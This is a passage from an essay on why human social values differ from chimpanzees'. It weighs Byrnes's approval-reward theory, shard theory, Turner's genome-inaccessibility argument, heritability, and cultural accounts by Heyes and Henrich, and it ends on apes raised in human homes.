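People can get these rewards just by thinking. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, and feels pleased at once. In a simpler design where only real events counted, a person who saw a spider could feel better by closing their eyes. The predictors prevent this by setting off the innate reaction whenever the person believes a spider is near.

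In the same way, imagining a friend's approval produces a faint version of the reward for getting it. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* (2025) that this is what pride is. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels good while wearing a pair alone, because he briefly imagines their approval. Byrnes guesses that an ordinary person might do this 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing, but nobody has measured it.

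Approval reward would also make people care about their reputation, since it feels good to be around people who like and admire them. It would make them follow norms, because doing what their friends think is right pleases those friends. The norms could be almost anything, from honesty to skateboarding, but they would come from people who matter to them, as when thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds but ignore forty-year-olds.

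These effects could last when nobody is watching, as when people give blood or money to strangers in private. Byrnes thinks approval reward discourages people at least a little from breaking a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which makes people anxious even though they know the spider can't escape. He expects the effect to have limits, and some people break norms once they feel safe.

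The theory may also explain why people can want one thing and endorse another. When a man thinks about himself as a smoker, he tends to picture how he looks from outside, which brings to mind what his friends would think. If they admire people who quit, he likes the idea of being someone who quits, even though he still craves the cigarette. Byrnes's own example is a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. He will regard walking as his real wish and reading as a bad habit if his friends admire the outdoors, and the reverse if they are bookish.

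Punishment is harder to explain. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that approval reward can't explain why people *started* to punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar earns approval only if others already see it as a sign of honesty, and they would have no reason to if nobody had ever punished liars.

Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, such as a sister who wants sushi when you want pizza. Everyone then learns that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what they do, so a girl who wants to impress an honest friend can do it by getting angry with a liar. The reply is plausible, but Byrnes says he hasn't worked out the mechanism that makes people treat an inconvenient sister as a temporary enemy.

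### What the theory implies about chimpanzees

Byrnes doesn't claim that these drives are unique to humans. His preprint doesn't compare people with chimpanzees, but it cites experiments on rats that suggest the drives are old. In one, by Márquez and colleagues, rats helped other rats by choosing an arm of a T-shaped maze. In another, by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the circuit "at least plausibly present even in rodents".

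He adds that neither experiment needs his circuit to explain it. A rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He has also suggested that the Arabian babbler, a bird, may have something like the human drive to be admired.

To explain why humans differ from chimpanzees, we therefore have to go further than Byrnes does. Both species may have the same circuit with different settings, although this is an inference from his theory and not part of it. Suppose f for an unfamiliar adult starts at +0.2 in humans and −0.2 in chimpanzees. A stranger's distress would then be slightly unpleasant for a human and slightly pleasant for a chimpanzee, even though the human circuit had no new parts. Or humans may become more aroused than chimpanzees do when someone looks at them, which would strengthen approval reward in particular.

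But the same circuit would produce different wants in a different learner or environment. If a chimpanzee is worse at working out what others feel, its p will usually be close to zero, and it will seem indifferent even with human settings for a and f. A child whom adults constantly look at, talk to and praise will get far more approval reward than a young ape with the same drives. Byrnes's theory explains how evolved motives could account for the difference, but doesn't show that they do.

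### Why human ancestors might have needed new motives

If human social drives became stronger or changed in kind, something must have favoured this in our ancestors but not in those of chimpanzees. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy thinks it was shared childcare. Kindred Media's *Why Don’t Healthy Humans Act Like Apes?* retells the opening of her book *Mothers and Others*, in which she asks readers to imagine a plane full of chimpanzees. Human passengers put up with crowding, bumping and other people's crying babies for hours, but Hrdy doubts that many of the chimpanzees would arrive unharmed.

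A chimpanzee infant can more or less count on its mother's care. On Hrdy's account, our ancestors' infants also depended on helpers who could choose whether to help, and their mothers were more likely to give up on them without that help. Infants who were good at noticing other people's moods and keen to please them got more care and survived more often. The new motives, in this view, are babies' eagerness to engage and please other people and adults' interest in babies who aren't their own. Hrdy believes these motives began to evolve before human brains grew large.

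Her hypothesis would be weaker if shared care began only after brains had expanded, because it then couldn't have helped make that expansion possible. It would also be weaker if other primates that share childcare were no more generous than those that don't, or if babies became eager to please only after pleasing others had brought them food and comfort.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes, thinks the selection pressure acted on adults. Human ancestors came to depend on one another for food much more than other apes do, and a person nobody wanted as a partner went hungry. He argues that humans evolved *shared intentionality*, the ability and the motive to form a joint goal with someone and attend to things together. By about their first birthday, babies point at a dog or an aeroplane apparently just so that someone else will look at it too.

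The best evidence for a separate motive comes from experiments in which cooperating brings an individual no extra food. When chimpanzees could get the same food either alone or with a partner, they had no preference, but young children overwhelmingly chose to work with the partner. Chimpanzees also stopped cooperating as soon as they had their own reward, while children tended to continue until their partner had one too.

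These experiments show a difference in what the two species want, since both understood how to cooperate. But the children had already spent their lives among people who encouraged cooperation, so the difference may not be innate. Tomasello's theory would be doubtful if children in some societies lacked the preference for cooperating, or if chimpanzees in better conditions developed it.

The new motive also has to be narrower than a general willingness to help, because chimpanzees help too. Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation in Chimpanzees Reveals Aspects of Our Evolutionary Past* describes a test in which a researcher reached for a stick that had landed in a chimpanzee's room, made straining noises and called the ape by name. On average, the chimpanzees handed over the stick without any reward.

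Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed in 2011 that the important selection pressure came from culture itself. Once groups enforced customs, people who broke them lost partners or were punished, and the customs often contained useful knowledge that nobody fully understood. Selection then favoured people with an inherited readiness to learn whatever rules their culture had and to want to keep them. This evolved *norm psychology* would include shame and guilt at breaking a rule, pride in keeping it and dislike of people who break it.

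The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes this in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, arguing that the evidence fits a cultural explanation better than one based on inherited mechanisms specialised for rules. She would study norms through how people comply with them, enforce them and comment on them. She allows for small inherited changes in attention, motivation and the rewards of social life. Approval reward is close to what she allows, because it would make people follow norms without any circuit devoted to norms. Chudek and Henrich's stronger claim needs evidence that people process rules differently from other things they learn, and do so before anyone could have taught them to.

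Their claim would also be too broad if other animals had norms. De Waal (2014) asks in *Natural normativity* whether animals seek certain social outcomes and correct one another for departing from them. If chimpanzees do, humans inherited part of their norm psychology from an ape ancestor.

The three pressures could easily have acted together, perhaps along with the selection against aggression that *Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) proposes. That makes them hard to test separately, because each would have made people unusually sociable.

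### From a motive to a mechanism

The main objection to all these proposals is that they name a motive without explaining it. If children cooperate because they have a motive to share goals, we still need to know what in the brain detects a shared goal and marks it as good. Hrdy, Tomasello, and Chudek and Henrich explain why such motives would have been useful. But many useful motives never evolved, and natural selection can't favor a motive to follow norms if no genome can produce it.

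Byrnes at least proposes a mechanism. His circuit might explain both why Hrdy's babies would find it rewarding when adults were pleased with them and why people follow norms. For Tomasello's babies, he suggests a simpler mechanism, a direct connection from the social attention reflex to pleasure, which would make it rewarding just to pay attention to other people. However, Byrnes admits that the neurons supposed to represent friend and enemy have not yet been identified.

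The best reply comes from experiments on rodents. Researchers can make a male mouse attack by stimulating a small group of cells in its hypothalamus, so a genome can evidently build circuits for at least some social behaviour. Byrnes argues that this makes similar circuits more plausible in humans. He compares them with the circuits for hunger. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each suppresses the other. The hunger neurons also dull pain and make food more rewarding. Byrnes expects the circuits that distinguish friends from enemies to work in the same way.

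Byrnes's theory also suggests an experiment. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that detect faces or other signs of a fellow animal, trace where their signals go, and test each destination to look for the social attention reflex. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and Byrnes thinks one is possible within years.

Attack is a much easier case than sympathy, though, because a mouse can recognise a rival by smell and the circuit only has to trigger a fixed behaviour. No rodent experiment has yet confirmed the step that matters most for human values, in which a fixed circuit detects another animal's feelings from learned concepts.

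The rodent evidence also fits poorly with the view that human motives are entirely new. If rats have a circuit for compassion, chimpanzees very probably have one too, because the common ancestor of rats and humans was also an ancestor of chimpanzees. The more the rodent evidence supports Byrnes's mechanism, the more likely it is that humans have a stronger or more easily triggered version of an old drive. Such a change could still greatly affect what people want.

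## The case for a larger learner with the old motives

If even rats have a basic form of compassion, humans may have no new motives. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues in the National Humanities Center's *Morals without God?* that people have "no basic wants or needs that are not also present in our close relatives". The monkeys and apes he worked with strove for power, enjoyed sex, wanted security and affection, killed over territory, and valued trust and cooperation. De Waal thinks the human brain is larger but has no new parts and, judging by its neuron counts, is a scaled-up monkey brain.

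Some of de Waal's evidence comes from an old chimpanzee called Peony, whose arthritis sometimes made walking hard. He describes how an unrelated younger female put both hands on Peony's behind and pushed her up into the climbing frame where other apes were grooming. Younger females also ran ahead of her to the water spigot, filled their mouths and came back to spit the water into hers.

De Waal quotes Charles Darwin, who thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed nearly as far as a human's. This is an early version of the idea that humans have the old motives and a larger learner.

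Much of de Waal's claim depends on the word "basic". If someone pointed to a human want with no counterpart in apes, such as the wish to see a stranger's murderer punished, de Waal could reply that people build it out of more basic wants. His claim also allows for stronger versions of old drives, which researchers could easily miss by counting neurons.

De Waal himself is reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because there is no evidence that other animals judge actions that don't affect them. The closest behaviour he reports is high-ranking males settling disputes impartially and females dragging reluctant males together to make up after a fight. But these animals live in the same group, so the disputes affect them too. If human motives are the old ones, learning has to turn wants such as peace in one's own group into judgements about people one will never meet.

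### From a slice of cake to a principle

Suppose a girl hates getting less than her brother. This motive is probably old, since monkeys also protest when a neighbour gets better food for the same work. When her brother gets the bigger slice of cake, she finds that shouting "I want more" doesn't work, but saying "it's not fair" gets her an equal slice. Credit assignment then strengthens the thought about equal shares because it worked.

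A learner who abstracts poorly might connect the reward only with cake and her brother. A child who can represent a rule will try it on sweets, bedtimes and turns on the swing, and her brother will hold her to it. Years later she hears of a country where some people aren't allowed to vote. The rule fits that case too, so the news bothers her even though she loses nothing.

Concern for distant strangers could develop in a similar way. The girl already wants the boy next door to be well. When she reads about a boy who lost his home in a flood, and understands that, like her neighbour, he has friends and a mother, some of the same thoughts become active. A chimpanzee never hears about distant strangers, so even one with the girl's motives would have no chance to extend them this far.

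A larger learner also gets better at exploiting people, which is a problem for this story. If the girl just likes smiles, she could learn to get them by flattery and to mention fairness only when she has the smaller slice. The far-sighted learner in the sharing example shared because it gained by doing so. To explain human values, the theory has to include a reason why people come to care about fairness itself, at least sometimes.

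### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have tried to explain how simple rewards could produce values that go beyond those rewards. In their *shard theory*, a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in some situations but not others. They call each such influence a *shard*, and the girl's pull towards friends is an example.

Pope set out the theory's assumptions in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. They resemble Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which simple innate circuits supply rewards to a system that learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next.

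Pope compares reward to a chisel. It shapes what a person values, but the person doesn't value the reward as such. For example, he doesn't think people want brain surgery that would convince them everything in the world was going well. This helps with the problem of the flattering girl. Once she wants to cheer up her friend, she won't necessarily stop wanting to when she finds an easier way to get smiles.

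Shards can also conflict. Pope and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, discussed people who hide Oreos from themselves to stay healthy. Someone who gave fixed weights to Oreos and to health would compare the two and gain nothing by hiding the Oreos. But hiding them makes sense if the desire for an Oreo becomes active mainly when one is in view. The person's health shards are active during planning, and can lead the person to keep the Oreos out of sight so that the Oreo shard stays inactive.

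Pope describes values as more like "negotiated coalitions" than a single final goal. He used to think that shards would make every deal that benefited all of them, so that a person would end up acting as if they had one consistent goal. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because it would require predicting every situation in which each shard might become active.

Shards can respond to thoughts as well as to sights and sounds, which is their most important feature for explaining justice and concern for strangers. Pope gives the example of a shard that becomes active when a person notices they are thinking rudely, and pushes them to stop. Filan objected that he is a vegan, and that an abstract principle does affect what he orders. Pope tentatively suggested that people acquire a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, so someone who thinks suffering is bad for people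 may feel uncomfortable ignoring it in fish. Pope also thinks feedback from others affects which of their own wants people endorse.

These suggestions make the path from cake to voting rights more believable, but they came after the facts they explain. Pope admits that most of the theory's successes are also explanations after the fact. He gives an innate anxiety about tall sunflowers as an example of something the theory correctly rules out, since people don't have it and no reward circuit for it exists, but other theories of motivation would rule it out too. To test the theory, researchers would have to check whether people with similar drives but different histories of reward come to value different things in the way it predicts.

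Neither the interview nor Turner's essay on what genes can specify, discussed below, compares humans with chimpanzees. The closest either man comes is a discussion of human ancestors in Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew larger or more efficient, but that this mattered little until culture let each generation pass on some of what it had learned. He estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what it learns reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

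This argument is about what humans can do rather than what they want, but one of Pope's points applies to both. He says each person learns from scratch in the world they are born into, so it is a mistake to think of modern people as brains that developed in the ancestral world and were then placed in a new one. Two people with much the same genes can therefore develop different values from different experiences, without any change in their drives.

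### Whether genes can specify a drive about strangers

Pope and Turner also have a reason for doubting that evolution could have added the drives that would explain human values more directly. Turner makes the argument in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out close to random. Each person builds the model through learning.
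2. The neurons that represent a concept such as death are therefore in no predictable place. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. Genes can connect an innate circuit to a signal only if they can specify in advance where that signal will be.
4. So genes can't directly specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, and stays silent when they don't.

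This is the *information inaccessibility* argument, which Turner relates to Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. He also compares it to a problem in AI. A programmer who wants an AI system to value trees can't write code in advance that finds the system's concept of a tree, because nobody knows how the system will represent trees until it has learned about them.

Turner also infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects when you are thinking about your family or about cheating on your partner, or when you think someone has higher status than you. He infers the same about a circuit that detects when you think someone is scamming you and makes you want to punish them. This matters here because many theories of human social motives seem to need circuits like these.

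The first premise is the most disputed, but the conclusion may not depend on it. Turner notes that random initial connections in the cortex are sufficient for his argument, but that values might be inaccessible even if the cortex starts with more structure. The second premise is safe for individual neurons but less so for larger regions, as Turner himself discusses.

Suppose that all brains learn to detect edges in one place, then shapes in a second, and then people in a third, always in about the same position relative to the other two. A circuit could then supply concern for others by responding to activity in the third place. But people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would respond to the wrong place, and they would lose whatever concern it supplied. Since they do care about others, Turner concludes that the circuit either isn't important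 or doesn't exist. He thinks it doesn't exist.

Pope makes a broader version of this point on AXRP. He says that blind people's morals differ little from sighted people's, although their experience is very different and evolution probably did nothing to prepare their brains for blindness. He says the same of people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth. He thinks this suggests that human values are surprisingly easy to learn from very different kinds of experience.

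However, the example of blindness counts strongly only against a drive that depends on sight. A blind baby still hears voices and feels touch. If an innate drive could respond to either, blind people would grow up with it, and their values would be as normal as Pope says they are. So the evidence fits both a robust learning process and a drive with several triggers.

Turner admits that evolution might have found a different way to detect thoughts about people. He first estimated a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, then raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In August 2022, he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. Daniel Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and complained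 that calling something innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

This probably shouldn't have lowered the estimate much. Lehrman was right that labelling a behaviour doesn't explain it. But chicks reliably end up pecking, and genes could still have helped shape the development inside the egg that leads to it. Similarly, evolution could have favoured a drive to care about others even if that drive forms through a long developmental process.

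### Drives that the argument allows

The argument allows for some new innate drives. Turner accepts that genes can reach signals from the senses, because the nerve cells that carry them are in predictable places. His example is a circuit that connects to cells in the retina, detects cute faces and releases reward. He says such a circuit "seems totally fine to me". His argument is therefore compatible with humans having evolved a stronger reward for smiling faces, warm voices or gentle touch.

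On AXRP, Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. Salt water had never been rewarding to them, so they couldn't have learned from reward to approach the sprayer.

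Pope explains this in the same way as Byrnes, whose theory of social drives relies on similar predictors. Genes set up a small circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. The circuit learns to associate the sprayer with salt. When the rat's body is short of salt, an innate rule makes anything the circuit associates with salt attractive. Pope calls this link a "learned pointer". It lets an innate drive act on the rat's concept of a sprayer, even though genes never specified where in the brain that concept would be.

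The rats show that Turner's third premise is weaker than it looks. Genes don't need to encode a concept's location if they can specify a signal that a learning circuit will use to find it. Salt is an easy case, because the tongue detects it directly. A drive to help strangers in need is a harder one, because it would require a signal that accompanies other people's needs as reliably as a salty taste accompanies salt.

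Pope thinks some emotions might provide signals of this kind. An innate circuit might find something close to anger by detecting whatever tends to occur with both hunger and pain. It might also respond to patterns of brain-wide electrical activity, since scalp recordings can distinguish emotional states better than chance.

| Possible evolved change | Does information inaccessibility rule it out? |
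|---|---|
| A circuit wired directly to the concept of a stranger in need | Yes, if the premises are right |
| A stronger reward for friendly faces, voices or touch | No |
| A stronger tendency to look at faces | No |
| More reward from an inner state such as awe | Probably not, if Pope is right that innate circuits can detect the state |
| A circuit that learns which concepts go with an innate signal | No, but a suitable signal has to exist |

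The argument is therefore useful mainly because it limits what a new drive can look like. Anyone who proposes that humans evolved a motive to enforce norms or to care about humanity has to name the simple signal that the motive uses. But the argument gives no reason to think that such signals stayed the same while human brains grew.

A commenter on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the problem hardly arises. Evolution built many control circuits before there was a cortex, then connected the newer parts of the brain to them through signals from inside the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, so its models become tied to the old circuits as they form. The commenter points out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the old chemistry of fear.

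Turner answered by asking whether anyone knows this. He expects that some of it happens, but he sees no reason to assume that the genome can access the mental models that mattered in evolution, because his essay disputes that claim.

The thought of an armed man can set off an innate fear response, so learned concepts do become connected to old circuits. But the reply doesn't show that genes determined which concepts would be connected. The body's signals partly determine this, because a concept that predicts pain will become tied to pain. This works well for things that happen to one's own body, but a stranger's pain causes no pain in the girl's body. The reply therefore doesn't explain her concern for him unless something in his distress produces a signal in her.

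### Values that run in families

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory fits poorly with what is known about genes and values. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variation within a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = V(genes) / V(total)

V(genes) is the variation due to genes and V(total) is all the variation in the trait. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate is

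h² ≈ 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some measure of generosity and fraternal twins at 0.25 (invented figures), its heritability is about 0.5.

Miller argues that values are heritable, and that genetic influence on behaviour tends to increase as people grow up. If genes only supplied a few simple rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, he would expect genetic influence to shrink with age. He adds that genetic differences affect the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex that shard theory treats as learned.

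Pope accepts that values are partly heritable. He told AXRP that he isn't defending a blank slate, and that his starting guess for any value or behavioural trait is half genes and half environment. His disagreement is about how genes influence values. Someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably come to love ice cream, although no gene specifies that liking.

Filan asked how this could explain something as complicated as religious observance. Pope found this one of the harder cases. He suggested that people may differ in how much reward they get from feeling awe, which would make some people more likely to become religious or spiritual. He thinks culture mostly determines which religion a person belongs to.

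People may also inherit different settings for learning. Pope mentions the layout of the brain's regions, the amount of random noise in its neurons and how strongly babies attend to faces. A child who looks at faces a little more than others do will learn more about people, and this small difference could grow into a large difference in what she cares about.

Byrnes thinks we should expect the increase with age, because people need time to find ways of living that suit their innate rewards. For example, a child who would love sailing won't discover it if her parents live far from the sea, but as an adult she can move. Twins who grew up apart might become more alike for the same reason. Large-scale genetic influences on the cortex aren't a serious problem either, since genes can determine how its regions connect without determining what each region learns.

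These replies are good, but they are flexible enough to fit almost any level of heritability. A more basic problem is that heritability measures differences *between people*, and we want to explain a difference between people and chimpanzees. If every human had an equally strong innate drive to help strangers, and no chimpanzee had it, the difference between the species would be genetic. But because the drive wouldn't vary among humans, it would add nothing to the heritability of helpfulness.

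A trait can also be heritable within a species even when upbringing explains the whole difference between species. Suppose humans and another primate species had the same range of drives, and humans were kinder only because adults praise kind children. Some children would enjoy praise more than others for genetic reasons, so twin studies might well find that kindness was 50% heritable.

Heritability bears on the question indirectly, because natural selection can only change a trait if some of its variation is heritable. If our ancestors' social values were nearly as heritable as Pope expects ours to be, selection could have shifted them by adjusting existing rewards and learning settings, without adding a new circuit. This makes an evolved change in human motives more plausible, but it doesn't show that one happened.

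### Whether sympathy comes free with learning

The bodily signals that tie the girl's fears to her own pain don't explain why she minds when someone else gets hurt. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the overlap between the thought of another person's pain and the thought of her own is enough to explain it, because a brain that predicts how good or bad a situation will be has to generalise from past situations to new ones. If Millidge is right, any capable learner that feels pain should have some sympathy.

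A small model shows how the girl could unlearn this kind of sympathy, as Byrnes expects. Suppose that she judges a fall by adding up weights for whatever she notices about it:

V(her own fall) = w(hurt) + w(me)

V(the boy's fall) = w(hurt) + w(someone else)

All the weights start at zero, and each of her own falls is worth −1 to her. After she has fallen many times, learning has split that −1 equally between w(hurt) and w(me), so both are −0.5. When she first sees the boy fall, her prediction is −0.5 + 0 = −0.5, so she is upset for him, about half as much as she would be for herself. This is the sympathy Millidge describes, and she learned it without having an innate drive for it.

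But the boy's fall doesn't hurt her, so her prediction was wrong by 0.5. Suppose she corrects each of the two weights by a quarter of the error.

| Time she sees the boy fall | What she predicts | w(hurt) afterwards | w(someone else) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.27 | +0.23 |

By the fifth time, she predicts only −0.03 and hardly minds. If she then falls over herself, w(hurt) becomes more negative again and a little of her sympathy returns, so she predicts −0.09 for the boy. Over a lifetime, though, she would learn that only her own falls hurt her, and her sympathy would disappear.

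In this model, sympathy lasts only in a learner that can't tell its own pain from someone else's. Such a learner has one weight, which stays around −0.5 if half the falls it encounters are its own. A larger learner would be better at telling the two apart, so it would lose its sympathy faster. If so, Millidge's argument doesn't help explain why the larger-brained species cares more about strangers. But a larger learner may also understand more deeply what it is like to be someone else, which would increase the initial overlap.

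Experiments are needed to measure how fast real brains unlearn sympathy, but everyday experience seems to favour Byrnes. Many adults have watched hundreds of people get hurt in films, without being harmed themselves, and still wince. Something must be renewing the reaction or keeping it from being unlearned, perhaps the pause in learning that Byrnes proposes.

But in the model, other people's pain has no consequences for the girl, which is rarely true of people she knows. If the boy breaks his arm, he can't come out to play. If she comforts him, his mother thanks her and her own parents tell her how kind she is. If she laughs, they get angry. Her sympathy keeps predicting things that matter to her, so ordinary learning should not remove it. A young chimpanzee with the same drives and an equally good brain would have nobody to praise it for being kind.

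## The case for culture, and the evidence from upbringing

On the cultural view, human values differ from those of apes mainly because of how other people treat a growing child. Everyone in this debate accepts that children learn particular rules from others, such as what to wear or whom they may marry. They disagree about where the readiness to have rules comes from. Cecilia Heyes thinks children learn that too. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks it is now partly in our genes, because people have lived under cultural rules for so long.

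### Learning to think in rules

Heyes compares norms with reading. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a reading circuit, so children have to build the skill from abilities they already have, with years of help from adults. She uses the term *cognitive gadget* for a distinctively human way of thinking that children put together through contact with other people. She thinks the ability to reason about what people ought to do is one of these gadgets. Groups with a useful gadget pass it on to more learners, so gadgets can improve over generations without genetic change.

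The small inherited changes Heyes allows for are better general learning and memory, more attention to faces and voices, and stronger responses to social rewards. The last is a change in the reward function, so even this version of the cultural view includes a slight difference between human drives and those of other primates.

According to Heyes, early good behaviour needs nothing more than this. A toddler who gets a hug for handing over a toy does it again, just as a toddler who gets a toy by reaching for it reaches again. Heyes uses the example of Victorian children, who stood up whenever an adult came into the room, to explain why people go on to follow rules for their own sake. At first a child stood because adults smiled at her when she did. But the feeling of standing up came before a smile so often that it became pleasant in itself, much as the doorbell did for the girl whose friend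 lived next door.

A learned pleasure like this should fade if the smiles stop permanently. Heyes adds that habit can keep an action going without reward. Children also learn what others expect of them, and come to feel a vague unease as guilt or shame, which punishes them when nobody else is there to do it. Her theory can therefore explain why people are honest in private, but it doesn't predict how long that honesty would last in a community that had stopped caring about it.

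Both sides cite the same experiments as evidence. In one type, a three-year-old watches an adult do something with an unfamiliar object, then sees a puppet do it differently, and many children tell the puppet to stop. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, take this as evidence that children expect the world to have rules, because they object even when nobody has told them there is a right way.

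Heyes has a simpler explanation for the child's protest. The child saw the adult's version a minute ago, so the puppet's version surprises her, and surprises are often unpleasant. The child has also learned that "No!" tends to make people stop. To test this explanation, Heyes suggests rewarding children for doing the opposite of an adult before they meet the puppet. If Heyes is right, they should then protest when the puppet *copies* the adult. If children have an innate readiness to enforce rules, the rewards should make little difference. This would be a good test, but nobody had run it when she proposed it.

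Heyes's evidence that older children learn to reason about rules comes mostly from comparisons. By age three, Chinese children are kinder to people they have seen help someone else, and German children are by age five. Western children use more words like "must" and "should" if their parents do. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it when they explain the story to an adult. These results show that conversation affects how children reason about rules, and how soon. They are weaker evidence that conversation creates the ability, because parents who talk a lot about rules also pass on their genes, and because the German children catch up with the Chinese children.

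The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that there is a gadget. He suggests that people may think about norms the same way they think about anything else. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes concedes that Sterelny may be right. In that case, culture would supply the rules, and people would learn and follow them using good general learning abilities.

### Culture first, genes second

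Henrich and Muthukrishna begin with how helpless people are without culture. Lost European explorers often couldn't feed themselves in places like Australia or the Arctic because nobody had taught them how to find water there or make the plants safe to eat. Ancestors who learned these skills from others also learned how to behave and how to judge people who behaved differently. Groups could then enforce almost any custom, including harmful ones like foot-binding.

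Life under such customs would then have favoured an inherited readiness to learn and follow rules, the "norm psychology" proposed by Chudek and Henrich (2011) in *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*. Henrich and Muthukrishna think these customs would also have favoured self-control and a less violent temper, since hunter-gatherers today sometimes beat or execute people who repeatedly break the rules.

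Customs could also have made it useful to care about other people. Henrich and Muthukrishna imagine a band with five fishers, each of whom catches something on only 5% of days. The chance that one fisher catches nothing for a month is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so a family that depends on its own fisher goes without fish about one month in five. If all five families share, they go without only when every fisher fails for the whole month:

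0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005

If one fisher dies, the chance of a month without fish rises to 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002, more than four times what it was. Everyone in the band therefore has a stake in whether she lives, even people who hardly know her. In the simulations of Singh and colleagues, the best reward function depended on the environment, and a sharing custom changes the environment. An innate concern for the rest of the band might have been wasted effort until the custom made it worthwhile.

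Culture has probably changed human bodies in this way. People have small stomachs and weak jaws compared with other primates, which Henrich and Muthukrishna attribute to cooking. Henrich and Muthukrishna have less direct evidence that culture changed human motives, and some of it fits Heyes's theory equally well. For example, they cite brain scans in which reward circuits respond when people follow a norm that requires a sacrifice, but a learned pleasure would activate those circuits too.

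Their argument that culture came first is stronger. They think helpful customs spread partly because groups that had them did better than groups that didn't. In their model, competition between groups can sustain helping if

R × b > c, where R = C / (1 − C)

Here c is what the helper loses by helping, b is the benefit that helping brings, and C is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew interviewed 759 people from four ethnic groups in rural Kenya about their customs, and found that C between the groups was roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.15, the benefit has to be about six times the helper's loss. For genes, the same measure between African groups is about 0.002, so the benefit would have to be about 500 times the loss. Genes mix much more than customs because the children of migrants grow up with local customs but inherit their parents' genes.

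Competition between groups could therefore spread a custom of helping others fairly easily, but it could hardly spread a gene for doing so. Any genes for cooperation more likely spread because they helped the individuals who had them, for example by keeping them out of trouble in groups that already had customs.

Handley and Mathew also gave people short stories about sharing water, grazing and raiding cattle. The more another group's customs differed from their own, the less often people supported cooperating with its members. The Turkana, one of the four groups, considered it wrong to raid other Turkana, even distant ones, but not to raid neighbouring groups. Groups with different customs may also live further apart or have old feuds, so the customs may not be the cause. But a drive to care about all strangers equally would hardly explain this pattern.

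Heyes and Henrich agree on more than their labels suggest:

| | Heyes | Henrich |
|---|---|---|
| Particular rules | Children learn them from other people | Children learn them from other people |
| The ability to think in rules | Children learn this from other people too | Children develop it reliably, with help from genes that spread because groups had rules |
| Evolved changes in motivation | Stronger responses to social rewards | Less aggression, more self-control, and a readiness to keep and enforce rules |
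| A child who rarely heard anyone talk about rules | Would probably not learn to reason about them in the usual way | Would probably still look for rules and expect others to keep them |

The last row is an inference from their theories. Nobody could ethically raise a child that way to find out.

Heyes uses research on fear to answer the obvious objection that anything so useful for so long should have become innate, as behaviour did in some of Batali and Grundy's simulations. Snakes attract people's attention more than flowers do, which probably has a genetic basis. But people learn to fear snakes by the same process as they learn to fear flowers, and lose the fear just as fast. So even for an ancient danger, evolution seems to have changed what people notice without changing how they learn. This makes a special mechanism for rules less likely, though it is quite compatible with people having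 evolved stronger social drives.

### Apes in human homes

If upbringing matters most, an ape raised by people should come to want more of what people want. Several researchers have raised apes among people, though mostly to study language.

In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey spoken instructions sooner than Donald did, but she never said a word. Donald began to imitate her food barks.

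Allen and Beatrix Gardner avoided the problem of speech by using sign language with Washoe, a young chimpanzee who came to live with them in Nevada in 1966. She learned about 130 signs. She later adopted an infant, Loulis, who picked up dozens of signs even though people avoided signing in front of him. Apes can therefore pass on a human skill they have learned.

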